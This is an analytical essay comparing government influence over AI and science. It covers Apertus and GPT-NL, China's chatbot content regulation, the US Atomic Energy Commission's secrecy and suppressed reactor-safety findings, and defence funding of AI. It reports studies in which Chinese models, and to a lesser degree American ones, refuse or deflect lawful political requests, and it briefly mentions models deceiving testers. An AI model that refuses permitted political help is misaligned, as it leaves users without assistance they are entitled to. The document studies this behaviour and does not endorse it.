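Two EPFL professors and a research scientist at ETH Zurich lead the work. The team also chose the data, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). They trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of openly available text in more than 1,800 languages. They left out web pages whose owners had told AI companies not to collect them, even if the pages had been copied before the owners objected.

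For controversial subjects, the team wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" of 11 articles, based on values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. They then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and an average of 97% of those who took a side agreed with each article. This is weak evidence of a public mandate, because few people would object to an article about giving clear and accurate answers. The team did not ask residents how a model should discuss immigration or Switzerland's relations with the EU. Researcher control kept ministers out of these decisions, but also meant that nobody accountable to voters made them. The team plans to let other institutions and communities help revise the charter.

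Apertus learned to follow the charter using scores from another model, Qwen3-32B, which read the charter and rated possible answers from 1 to 9. Apertus was then trained to prefer the answers with high scores. Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so a model from a country with strict rules on political content influenced how a Swiss public model handles controversy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the scores against answers that Qwen had deliberately made worse, which tests whether Qwen can recognise quality but not whether it is politically neutral. Nobody has shown that this slanted Apertus, but a public lab could import another government's influence this way without any official asking for it.

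Outsiders can at least look for such a slant, because the team published almost everything: the weights, intermediate versions, training code, scripts for rebuilding the data, tests and the charter. If an official had an article of the charter rewritten, anyone could compare the two versions. A minister also could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. A public safety lab could not publish as much, since some of its models might be too dangerous to release, but it could publish its charter and every change to it.

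Apertus is far from the frontier. The larger version averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was already a year old. It scored 65% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 72% for OLMo 2 32B, an open model less than half its size. In July 2026, the team released Apertus 1.5, which also handles images and audio. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

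Some organizations use the model anyway. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, has used it to build a tool that searches years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. Politicians may dislike the tool, but it is hardly important enough for them to start a dispute with two universities.

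The Dutch government is funding a similar model, GPT-NL. According to *GPT‑NL*, by the research organisation TNO, the economics ministry allocated €13.5 million to the model, which TNO is building with SURF, an IT organisation for Dutch education and research, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The three organisations publish the code but release the weights only under a controlled licence, so that they know who uses the model and can tell users about changes. Publishers and other data providers get a share of the revenue and a say in the project through a "Content Board". The licence makes GPT-NL easier to control than Apertus, because an official who wanted to restrict its use could start with the list of licence holders.

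The European consortium OpenEuroLLM has just released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and much of its data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

### China's rules for public chatbots

China regulates chatbots regardless of who funds them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu explain the main regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Among other things, it bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

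In the second step, Article 17 requires companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

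A national standard turns "core socialist values" into tests, because engineers cannot measure the values themselves. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

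The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of socialist core values, including separatism and harm to the national image but also obscenity and the promotion of terrorism. Many of the others, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to a European regulator. The table gives the main numbers. The pass marks for refusals come from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions.

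| Part of the process | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Reject any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each of the first eight risks; update weekly |
| General test | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks; at least 90% of sampled answers must contain none of them |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500; the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
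| Questions the model must answer | At least 500; the model may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 |

The last row partly protects free speech. A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about China, because the questions it must answer cover the country's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". But the answers must avoid harming the national image, so a developer has a reason to train the model to give an acceptable account of Chinese politics, as well as to stay silent on some subjects.

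The regulator also checks services after release. During a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. Enforcement may be uneven. The English translation's editors doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

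### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and the other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

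When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No non-Chinese model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Answers that missed every key fact made up 8% to 22% of the Chinese models' responses, and 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models whose accuracy Pan and Xu measured. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

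Most of these models are old. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, with only the city names and the word for the government changed. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. For example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China.

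The models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise others in support of the government, but only 24% of requests that merely expressed support for it. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models restricted criticism more than those censors did, refusing 42% of requests to criticise the government without organising anyone.

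Counting only refusals also misses some of the political control. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English, avoided the request without refusing it, for example by sending the user to official channels.

### Deliberate rules or censored training text?

A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer told it to, or because censors had removed the subject from the Chinese internet before anyone trained a model on it. Keeping ministers away from a public lab would not fix the second problem.

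Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of censored training text from that of official rules. If censored text explained the refusals, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. The gap between the two groups was also considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, on which official rules were less likely to require silence. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins may explain its openness just as well.

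The language test is imperfect, because censored text in one language can affect answers in another. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model further on 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Almost 80% of the time, its answers in Chinese then favoured the government more than the original model's did. Waight and colleagues report on their project website that the effect carried over to other languages.

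But their work also suggests that propaganda in the training data is a poor explanation for refusals. They found that GPT-4o could complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, so it had probably learned from such text. This may have changed the tone of its answers, but GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. The comparison isn't perfect, because Chinese developers may use much more of this text. False answers are harder to interpret than refusals, since a model may call Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist because its training data contained too little about him.

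The most direct evidence of deliberate control comes from error messages. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, in which the service sometimes returned the message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Training on censored text would not produce that message, so someone must have built a filter.

None of this proves how much of the difference the law caused. Pan and Xu call their study observational, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was overcautious blocking by companies, general safety training that made the models avoid politics, or the training text. They did rule out misclassification as the reason three of the Chinese models refused plain criticism, because those models correctly labelled 95% of it as not organising anyone when asked to classify it.

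American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the American models refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about other places. Meta's Oversight Board found something similar in ten commercial models, mostly American. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the ten models refused 34% of requests to criticise the governments of five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. The Board ran its tests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Two of the models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused nothing, so developers can avoid this caution.

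### Money and legal power

Public money alone does not seem to produce censored models. Swiss and Dutch taxpayers fund language models, and no minister is known to have changed a model's answers. Most of the Chinese models in these studies come from private companies, yet they refuse political requests at rates far above any known for a democratic government's model. Private ownership of a lab therefore offers little protection against censorship if the state has legal power over its models' output.

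In Russia, the majority state-owned bank Sber makes the model GigaChat, while the technology company Yandex makes YandexGPT. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that both had very high refusal rates for questions asked in Russian about political figures, though some of the responses counted as refusals stated only that the model had no information about the person.

These cases do not show that a democracy could safely fund a frontier lab, because Switzerland and China differ in far more than their AI rules, including whether courts and newspapers can challenge the government. A content law might have much less effect in a country where developers can sue, and the American neutrality rules became softer after companies objected. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues tested Apertus or GPT-NL, so the main reason to believe these models are free of political slant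 is that there has been no scandal.

Nobody has had much reason to interfere with Apertus. A politician gains very little by slanting a model that translates documents in Ticino. If a third of voters asked the same model about a referendum, politicians would have good reason to fight over its charter. Apertus also ran on a supercomputer that scientists already shared, and EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* describes open calls to distribute another 10 to 20 million chip-hours in 2026. A frontier lab could not rely on shared computing in this way, so politicians would have more leverage over it.

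### Answers to the five questions

Chinese companies changed their training data and filters to satisfy the regulator, and their models refuse or avoid many political requests. No public evidence shows that Swiss or Dutch politicians changed the research, behaviour or publications of their countries' models.

Chinese developers had about four months between the publication of the 2025 standard and the date it took effect. Day-to-day control can be much faster. Companies are supposed to update their keyword lists every week, so a protest could become a blocked subject within seven days.

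Apertus is much easier to inspect than models covered by the Chinese rules. Anyone can read the Chinese regulation and the standard, but the standard's disclosure rules do not cover the keyword lists or test questions. A user who gets a vague answer may also not realise that the model is avoiding the subject.

China has not reversed its content rules. The 2025 standard built on a technical document from 2024 and added detail.

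China acted through published regulations, which shows that acting publicly and through law is not enough for democratic accountability. Chinese citizens can read the rule against harming the nation's image, but they cannot vote out the government that wrote it, and the rule limits what a chatbot will tell them about that government.

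## Secrecy and safety research at the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 to 1974

Nuclear technology, unlike the Swiss and Dutch language models, was dangerous enough from the start to be kept secret. For two decades the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed it and judged its safety. The AEC made the country's nuclear weapons, owned its nuclear laboratories, promoted nuclear power and, from 1954, regulated the power plants. Many of its internal papers are now public, so historians can see how officials treated unwelcome findings that they expected to keep private.

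### A civilian commission with a secrecy clause

After two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Congress had to decide who would take over the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that had built the bombs. The Army helped draft the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress and eventually President Harry Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

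Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put five civilians in charge and gave the military no role. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, got a senator to propose a military board alongside the civilians. Congress settled on a Military Liaison Committee. Restricted Data (2013), a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein, dates that change to April 1946, the month the bill also gained a "draconian" secrecy clause. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. *The Manhattan Project* calls the result a victory for supporters of civilian authority, though the civilians' main job was still to make bombs.

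Under the 1946 Act, nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power was "Restricted Data", which was secret until the AEC decided that publishing it was safe. Other information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, even if that person has never worked for the government.

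The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid wartime controls in peacetime. A book review from the Federation calls the policy "constitutionally questionable" and says it was most recently used against private work in 2001. Under a similar rule for AI, a student who discovered how to remove a model's safeguards could commit a crime by posting the method online, even if no official knew of the student or the method.

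The president appointed the five commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history by the nuclear regulator's own historian, reports that contractors did most of the AEC's work and had about 135,000 employees in 1952, compared with the AEC's 6,700. It also describes how Congress oversaw the AEC through a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to know about everything the AEC did. The committee was powerful and well informed, but it was one of nuclear power's strongest supporters.

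### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The AEC sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war.

Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and all of them opposed the crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They objected to a weapon whose power was limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, not to nuclear weapons in general. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb*, also told the AEC that it might be producing too little bomb material. In an annex, Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory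 Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, and five colleagues argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The commissioners were divided over the thermonuclear bomb. In their report to Truman, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they estimated that one bomb could obliterate at least 100 square miles, and wrote that the AEC could not finally resolve the question itself. In a separate *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who wanted the bomb, agreed that the weapon was horrible to contemplate but added, "All war is horrible." He also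 quoted an earlier scientific report that called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects to study. Truman ordered the programme in January 1950.

The decision to build the hydrogen bomb was mostly an example of democratic accountability. The advisers gave their honest opinion, nobody altered it, and an elected president overruled them on a question of national defence. But voters could not judge his decision properly, because the advisers' reasons stayed secret until the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of the weapons. After the government declassified the report, the physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in *Scientific American*, that the advisers had been basically correct.

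### Oppenheimer's security hearing

Four years later, the AEC used Oppenheimer's advice against him. In November 1953 a former Joint Committee official told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut him off from secrets, and the AEC, with Strauss now its chairman, suspended his security clearance. The charges included his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

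A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in private in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer could read classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not. The FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed reports of his conversations with his lawyers to Strauss. Oppenheimer could describe part of his own 1949 report only "in the very general terms" because it was still secret.

In 1954 the commission's personnel security board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners then voted four to one against him on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired. Strauss's majority opinion cited defects of character and dubious associations rather than Oppenheimer's 1949 advice against a crash program to build the bomb.

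The security concern had a real basis, since Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviets. But the AEC had known about this for years and could have protected its secrets by not renewing his contract. It is hard to explain the hearing without his policy views and his feud with Strauss.

Officials can use security clearances to control appointments without appearing to do so. A lab director who loses clearance keeps the title and salary but cannot read the lab's most important results. A public AI safety lab that did much classified work would give every future government this power over its senior staff.

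### WASH-740 and the study that did not officially exist

In 1954 Congress allowed companies to build nuclear power plants and told the AEC to both promote and regulate the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Controlling the Atom* (1984) describes how officials took safety seriously but did not want to slow the industry's growth.

Companies would not build nuclear plants if one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million in government compensation. To inform the debate over the law, the AEC's Brookhaven laboratory produced WASH-740, which estimated that a very bad accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

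The compensation law was due to expire in 1967, and in 1964 Representative Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, prompted an update of the 1957 accident study. Some AEC officials expected lower damage estimates because engineers had learned a lot since 1957. But the new plants were several times larger and contained more radioactive material. According to Walker, the Brookhaven team refused to assume that safety equipment would work, since its job was to find the worst accident nobody could rule out. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. Contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania, and damage could reach $17 billion.

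The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these numbers less frightening. It hired a company to estimate one from 1,500 reactor-years of operation without a catastrophe. The company was 95% certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. A simple calculation gives the same answer. If the real chance were 1 in 500, the probability of going 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (1 − 1/500)^1500, or about 5%. The operating record could therefore rule out a chance much higher than 1 in 500, but it could not show that the real chance was any lower. Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge of the update, added experts' opinions and drafted a figure as low as one in a billion, which was two million times lower than the company's upper limit.

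If the AEC published the damage estimates, opponents would use them against every proposed plant. If it assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage would be so small that companies would hardly need the compensation law. One commissioner, John Palfrey, wanted to publish the estimates. He told his colleagues they were arguing that the risk was small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to accept.

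He lost the argument. Beck had shown the drafts to the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, whose safety committee recommended sending Congress a brief statement instead. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent a two-page letter in which he wrote that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 report but gave no figures. Holifield had approved a draft of the letter. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a plant in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that no new report was "in existence or contemplated". Pesonen accused the AEC of suppression in *The Nation* that October, but the AEC did not release the papers until 1973.

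No politician appears to have ordered the commissioners to hide the study. They hid it because Congress had told them to help an industry grow, and that legal duty put the AEC under product pressure even though it was a public body. Industry representatives read the drafts, while the public could not. Walker thinks the update contained no vital new science, so engineers lost little. But the AEC was asking towns to accept reactors while withholding its own estimate of what an accident could do to them.

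### The emergency cooling tests

A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel melts. By 1966 the AEC's experts had realised that the concrete and steel building around a large reactor might not contain a melted core, so public safety depended on the emergency cooling. Nobody had tested it in a real accident or a realistic simulation of one.

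The AEC planned to do so at a small test reactor in Idaho by 1972. By early 1970 the expected date had slipped to late 1974. Walker blames the delay on a badly managed contractor, a redesign, strict construction standards and tight budgets. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, was also giving priority to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, just as companies were ordering dozens of these reactors.

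At the end of 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through a broken pipe without reaching the core. At about the same time, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that the metal tubes around the fuel could swell more, and become brittle at lower temperatures, than manufacturers had assumed. The tests only crudely imitated a power plant, but they cast doubt on the calculations behind the plants' safety systems.

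The AEC's handling of the results was worse than the results themselves. The AEC did not tell even the Joint Committee about the problem until two committee members heard about it on a visit to Idaho. The Idaho rig had already been taken apart, there was no money to rebuild it, and eight of the twelve researchers on related work were about to lose their jobs. The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. Less than four weeks later, the AEC issued interim safety rules without waiting for its own expert group to finish its review. It hurried partly because Congress was about to hold hearings and partly because President Richard Nixon had just made the breeder reactor part of his energy plan.

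William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, warned the AEC that his staff doubted the new rules. In December a licensing board refused to rely on them for a plant near New York. By then the AEC had agreed to a public hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973.

The hearing on emergency core cooling was not fully independent. Ford and Kendall (1974) point out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that AEC employees made up the board. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The AEC's own outside safety advisers refused to testify. Siess (1972) explained in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* that the advisers gave the public advice only in written consensus reports.

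Even so, the citizens' groups could question the AEC's experts in public, and Cottrell and other Oak Ridge researchers testified to the doubts they had expressed in internal letters. In December 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, for example by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

The critics were wrong about some things. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, had predicted that emergency cooling was likely to fail, but when the Idaho reactor finally ran its first nuclear test in 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that an appeals court also upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or slow twenty plants over the interim rules. But in 1971 the AEC was licensing plants without knowing how the tests would turn out.

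### Who removed Alvin Weinberg?

Alvin Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955. He believed strongly in nuclear power, but by the late 1960s he was worried about the safety of large reactors. He also preferred his own breeder design, which dissolved the fuel in molten salt, and thought it was safer than the one Shaw was developing.

In his 1994 memoir, excerpted in Energy from Thorium's *Quotes from Alvin Weinberg's autobiography* (2022), Weinberg recalls that Shaw had little confidence in a laboratory that was promoting the wrong reactor and being "troublesome over the question of reactor safety". He also recalls an exasperated Holifield telling him that if he was concerned about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy". In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's interview *A visit with Alvin Weinberg* (1995), he said that Holifield had also "quashed" a plan that Weinberg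 and two senators had been developing to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory.

Accounts of Weinberg's dismissal differ. According to *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Wadsworth, 2008), the management of Union Carbide, which ran the laboratory under contract, told him in 1972 that he was fired. He took a year's leave and formally resigned in December 1973. The Children's Museum of Oak Ridge holds the Nixon administration responsible and dates the firing to 1973. The year's leave explains the different dates, but responsibility is harder to establish. Weinberg thought that Shaw and Holifield wanted him out, although the company delivered the news.

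Weinberg's warnings about safety do not fully explain his removal as director. Congress and the AEC were entitled to choose one breeder reactor design and expect a laboratory they paid for to work on it. Weinberg conceded that his views were out of step, that he had been a director for a very long time, and that Holifield had brought in "millions and millions of dollars" for research. But if Weinberg remembered Holifield's remark correctly, the congressman with the most influence over the laboratory's budget considered concern about safety a reason to leave the field.

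The case also shows a drawback of having a contractor run a public AI lab, even though a contractor could pay higher salaries. Because the contractor wants to keep its contract, a politician who dislikes the lab's director may be able to get them removed without any formal power to do so.

### Why Congress split the AEC

By 1973 few people outside the industry trusted the AEC to regulate what it promoted. Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became its chair that year, moved safety research on ordinary reactors out of Shaw's division and pushed for that research to get much more money, but this came too late to save the AEC. That autumn's Arab oil embargo also gave Nixon a reason to want a single agency for research on all kinds of energy, and such an agency would be awkward to combine with a nuclear regulator.

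Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected power plants, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power. Weinberg had helped plan the research agency from a new job in Washington, little more than a year after Union Carbide fired him.

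### In the AEC's defence

The AEC paid for almost all the research that embarrassed it. Its own laboratories produced the damage estimates, the failed cooling tests and the findings about brittle fuel tubes. Reactor manufacturers thought much of this work was unnecessary and resisted requests to pay for more. In 1969 one industry executive complained that the Idaho project was "soaking up money and manpower". Without the AEC's funding, the industry would probably have learned about these problems later.

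Some of the secrecy was also justified, because detailed bomb designs would have helped other countries build weapons and public debate did not require publishing them. But the accident studies contained nothing a foreign army could use, and the AEC withheld them to protect public confidence in nuclear power. A habit of secrecy that began with weapons may have made this easier, though a company with no state secrets could have made the same choice.

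The public hearing helped because it gave outsiders the right to question the AEC's staff. Neither the five-member commission nor the Joint Committee had achieved this, even though both had access to nearly everything.

### Would an AI lab repeat this?

An AI lab could easily inherit the AEC's conflict of interest. The US testing centre already has a duty to help American AI companies by opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation. Even without such a duty, the staff of a lab would still have their own models to defend, and might be slow to report that a model had deceived its testers. Congress took twenty years to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. A new lab could have an outside body judge its models from the start.

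Projects inside a public AI safety lab would also compete for money, as they did at the AEC. Safety research on existing reactors continued under Shaw, but it took longer because he gave priority to a more exciting project. A lab under pressure to keep up with companies could likewise delay its safety tests each time it needed a bigger training run.

Government control over AI would be very different from the AEC's control over nuclear technology. In 1946 the government owned all the country's bomb fuel and the factories that made it. No company could build a reactor to check the AEC's results, and from 1954 companies needed its permission to operate a nuclear power plant. Today private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. Some of the AEC's old laboratories now work on AI for the Energy Department, but they are not ahead of the companies.

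This would make some abuses harder. If a minister suppressed a finding about a common weakness in AI models, researchers at a company or university might well discover it within months, and a fired director could find another job in the field much more easily than Weinberg could find another national laboratory. A born-secret rule would also be difficult to enforce on the thousands of people with access to public model weights, because anyone with the file can copy it, whereas uranium is scarce, heavy and easy to guard.

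Without regulatory powers, a public lab would also be less able to slow AI development. The AEC could delay every reactor in the country by withholding licences, whereas the lab could hold back only its own models while companies continued to release theirs.

### Answers to the five questions

The table covers the first, third and fourth questions.

| Episode | What changed | When outsiders could see it | Reversal |
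| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Truman overruled his scientific advisers | They learned of the decision in January 1950, but could not read the advice until the 1970s | None |
| Oppenheimer's hearing, 1954 | The government lost a leading adviser | The AEC published the transcript within weeks | The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death |
| WASH-740 update, 1965 | The AEC withheld its damage estimates | Pesonen suspected it within months; the papers came out in 1973 | Release after eight years |
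| Cooling tests, 1971 | The AEC kept the results quiet and rushed out interim rules | After about three months, through the press | Stricter rules in December 1973 |
| Weinberg's removal, 1972 | Oak Ridge lost its director | His departure was public, but the reasons were disputed | None |

The speed of political decisions varied a lot. Truman took three months to decide on the hydrogen bomb, while the cuts to reactor safety research took several years. Scientists could not plan for the suspension of Oppenheimer's clearance or Weinberg's dismissal.

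Truman acted under his legal authority as president, and the AEC removed Oppenheimer's clearance by a formal vote, though after an unfair hearing. The two decisions about reactor safety were much less formal, and nobody could appeal against them. Officials hid the WASH-740 update through a vague letter and a few telephone calls, and Weinberg's employer dismissed him without any public act by the government.

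## Defence funding of AI research, from DARPA to the Genesis Mission

Military agencies have funded American AI research since the early 1960s, when few others would. They sometimes gave researchers great scientific freedom and sometimes tied the money to specific weapons. A public AI safety lab would be tempted by the same money, so it matters how earlier publicly funded AI projects came to work on national security.

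### From open-ended grants to military relevance

The US Defense Department created the research agency now called DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In 1962 DARPA hired the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider to run research on military command and control. Licklider thought commanders would need computers they could work with interactively, and he used this broad idea to justify large grants to a few researchers he trusted. In 1963 a grant of about $2 million started MIT's Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. Although the money came from the defence budget, DARPA gave these researchers little direction.

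In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, added a clause to the annual defence bill that limited this freedom by banning military funding for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Mansfield wanted to make universities less dependent on the military and expected the civilian National Science Foundation to take over funding basic research, but the foundation replaced only part of the money. Researchers who stayed with DARPA therefore had to show more military relevance, which was nearly the opposite of what Mansfield intended.

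Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA did not return to Licklider's approach. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975, asked AI researchers for concrete goals, costs and tests of progress.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on faster computers and machine intelligence. It had three showpiece applications: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the extra spending at $1 billion by 1993.

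The programme did not produce machine intelligence. In 1985 its vehicle followed a road near Denver at a slow walking pace, and shadows could confuse it. After 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, Jacob Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply because he thought the field had promised too much. The programme did advance parallel computing, in which many processors share a task. DART, a logistics planner that DARPA funded in the same period, helped move troops and equipment for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA later said DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI.

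Safety criticism came from outside. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, warned that AI systems fail unpredictably in situations their designers did not foresee, and that such situations are common in battle.

### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to use AI in science. The department's laboratories include Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

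The department is building a shared platform of supercomputers, government data, AI agents and automated laboratories, and training models for particular sciences. Researchers mostly rely on companies for general-purpose models, so the project is not a public frontier lab.

Politicians directly control the Genesis Mission's priorities. The president's science adviser leads the mission, and the energy secretary may choose a political appointee to run it from day to day. The secretary must update the mission's list of research challenges every year, partly to fit the administration's priorities.

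The sums are large for science but small for frontier AI. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that this included $30 million for a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory to build "self-improving AI models". In March 2026 the department offered research teams another $293 million.

The government's July pledge of $5 billion for AI in science comes from more than 15 agencies and includes datasets and facilities as well as grants. Companies have committed a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). About 70 organisations have joined the Genesis Mission's consortium.

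Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in a little over four days. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its impact. In another interview, he disputed reports that his office was diverting money from other research to Genesis (Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

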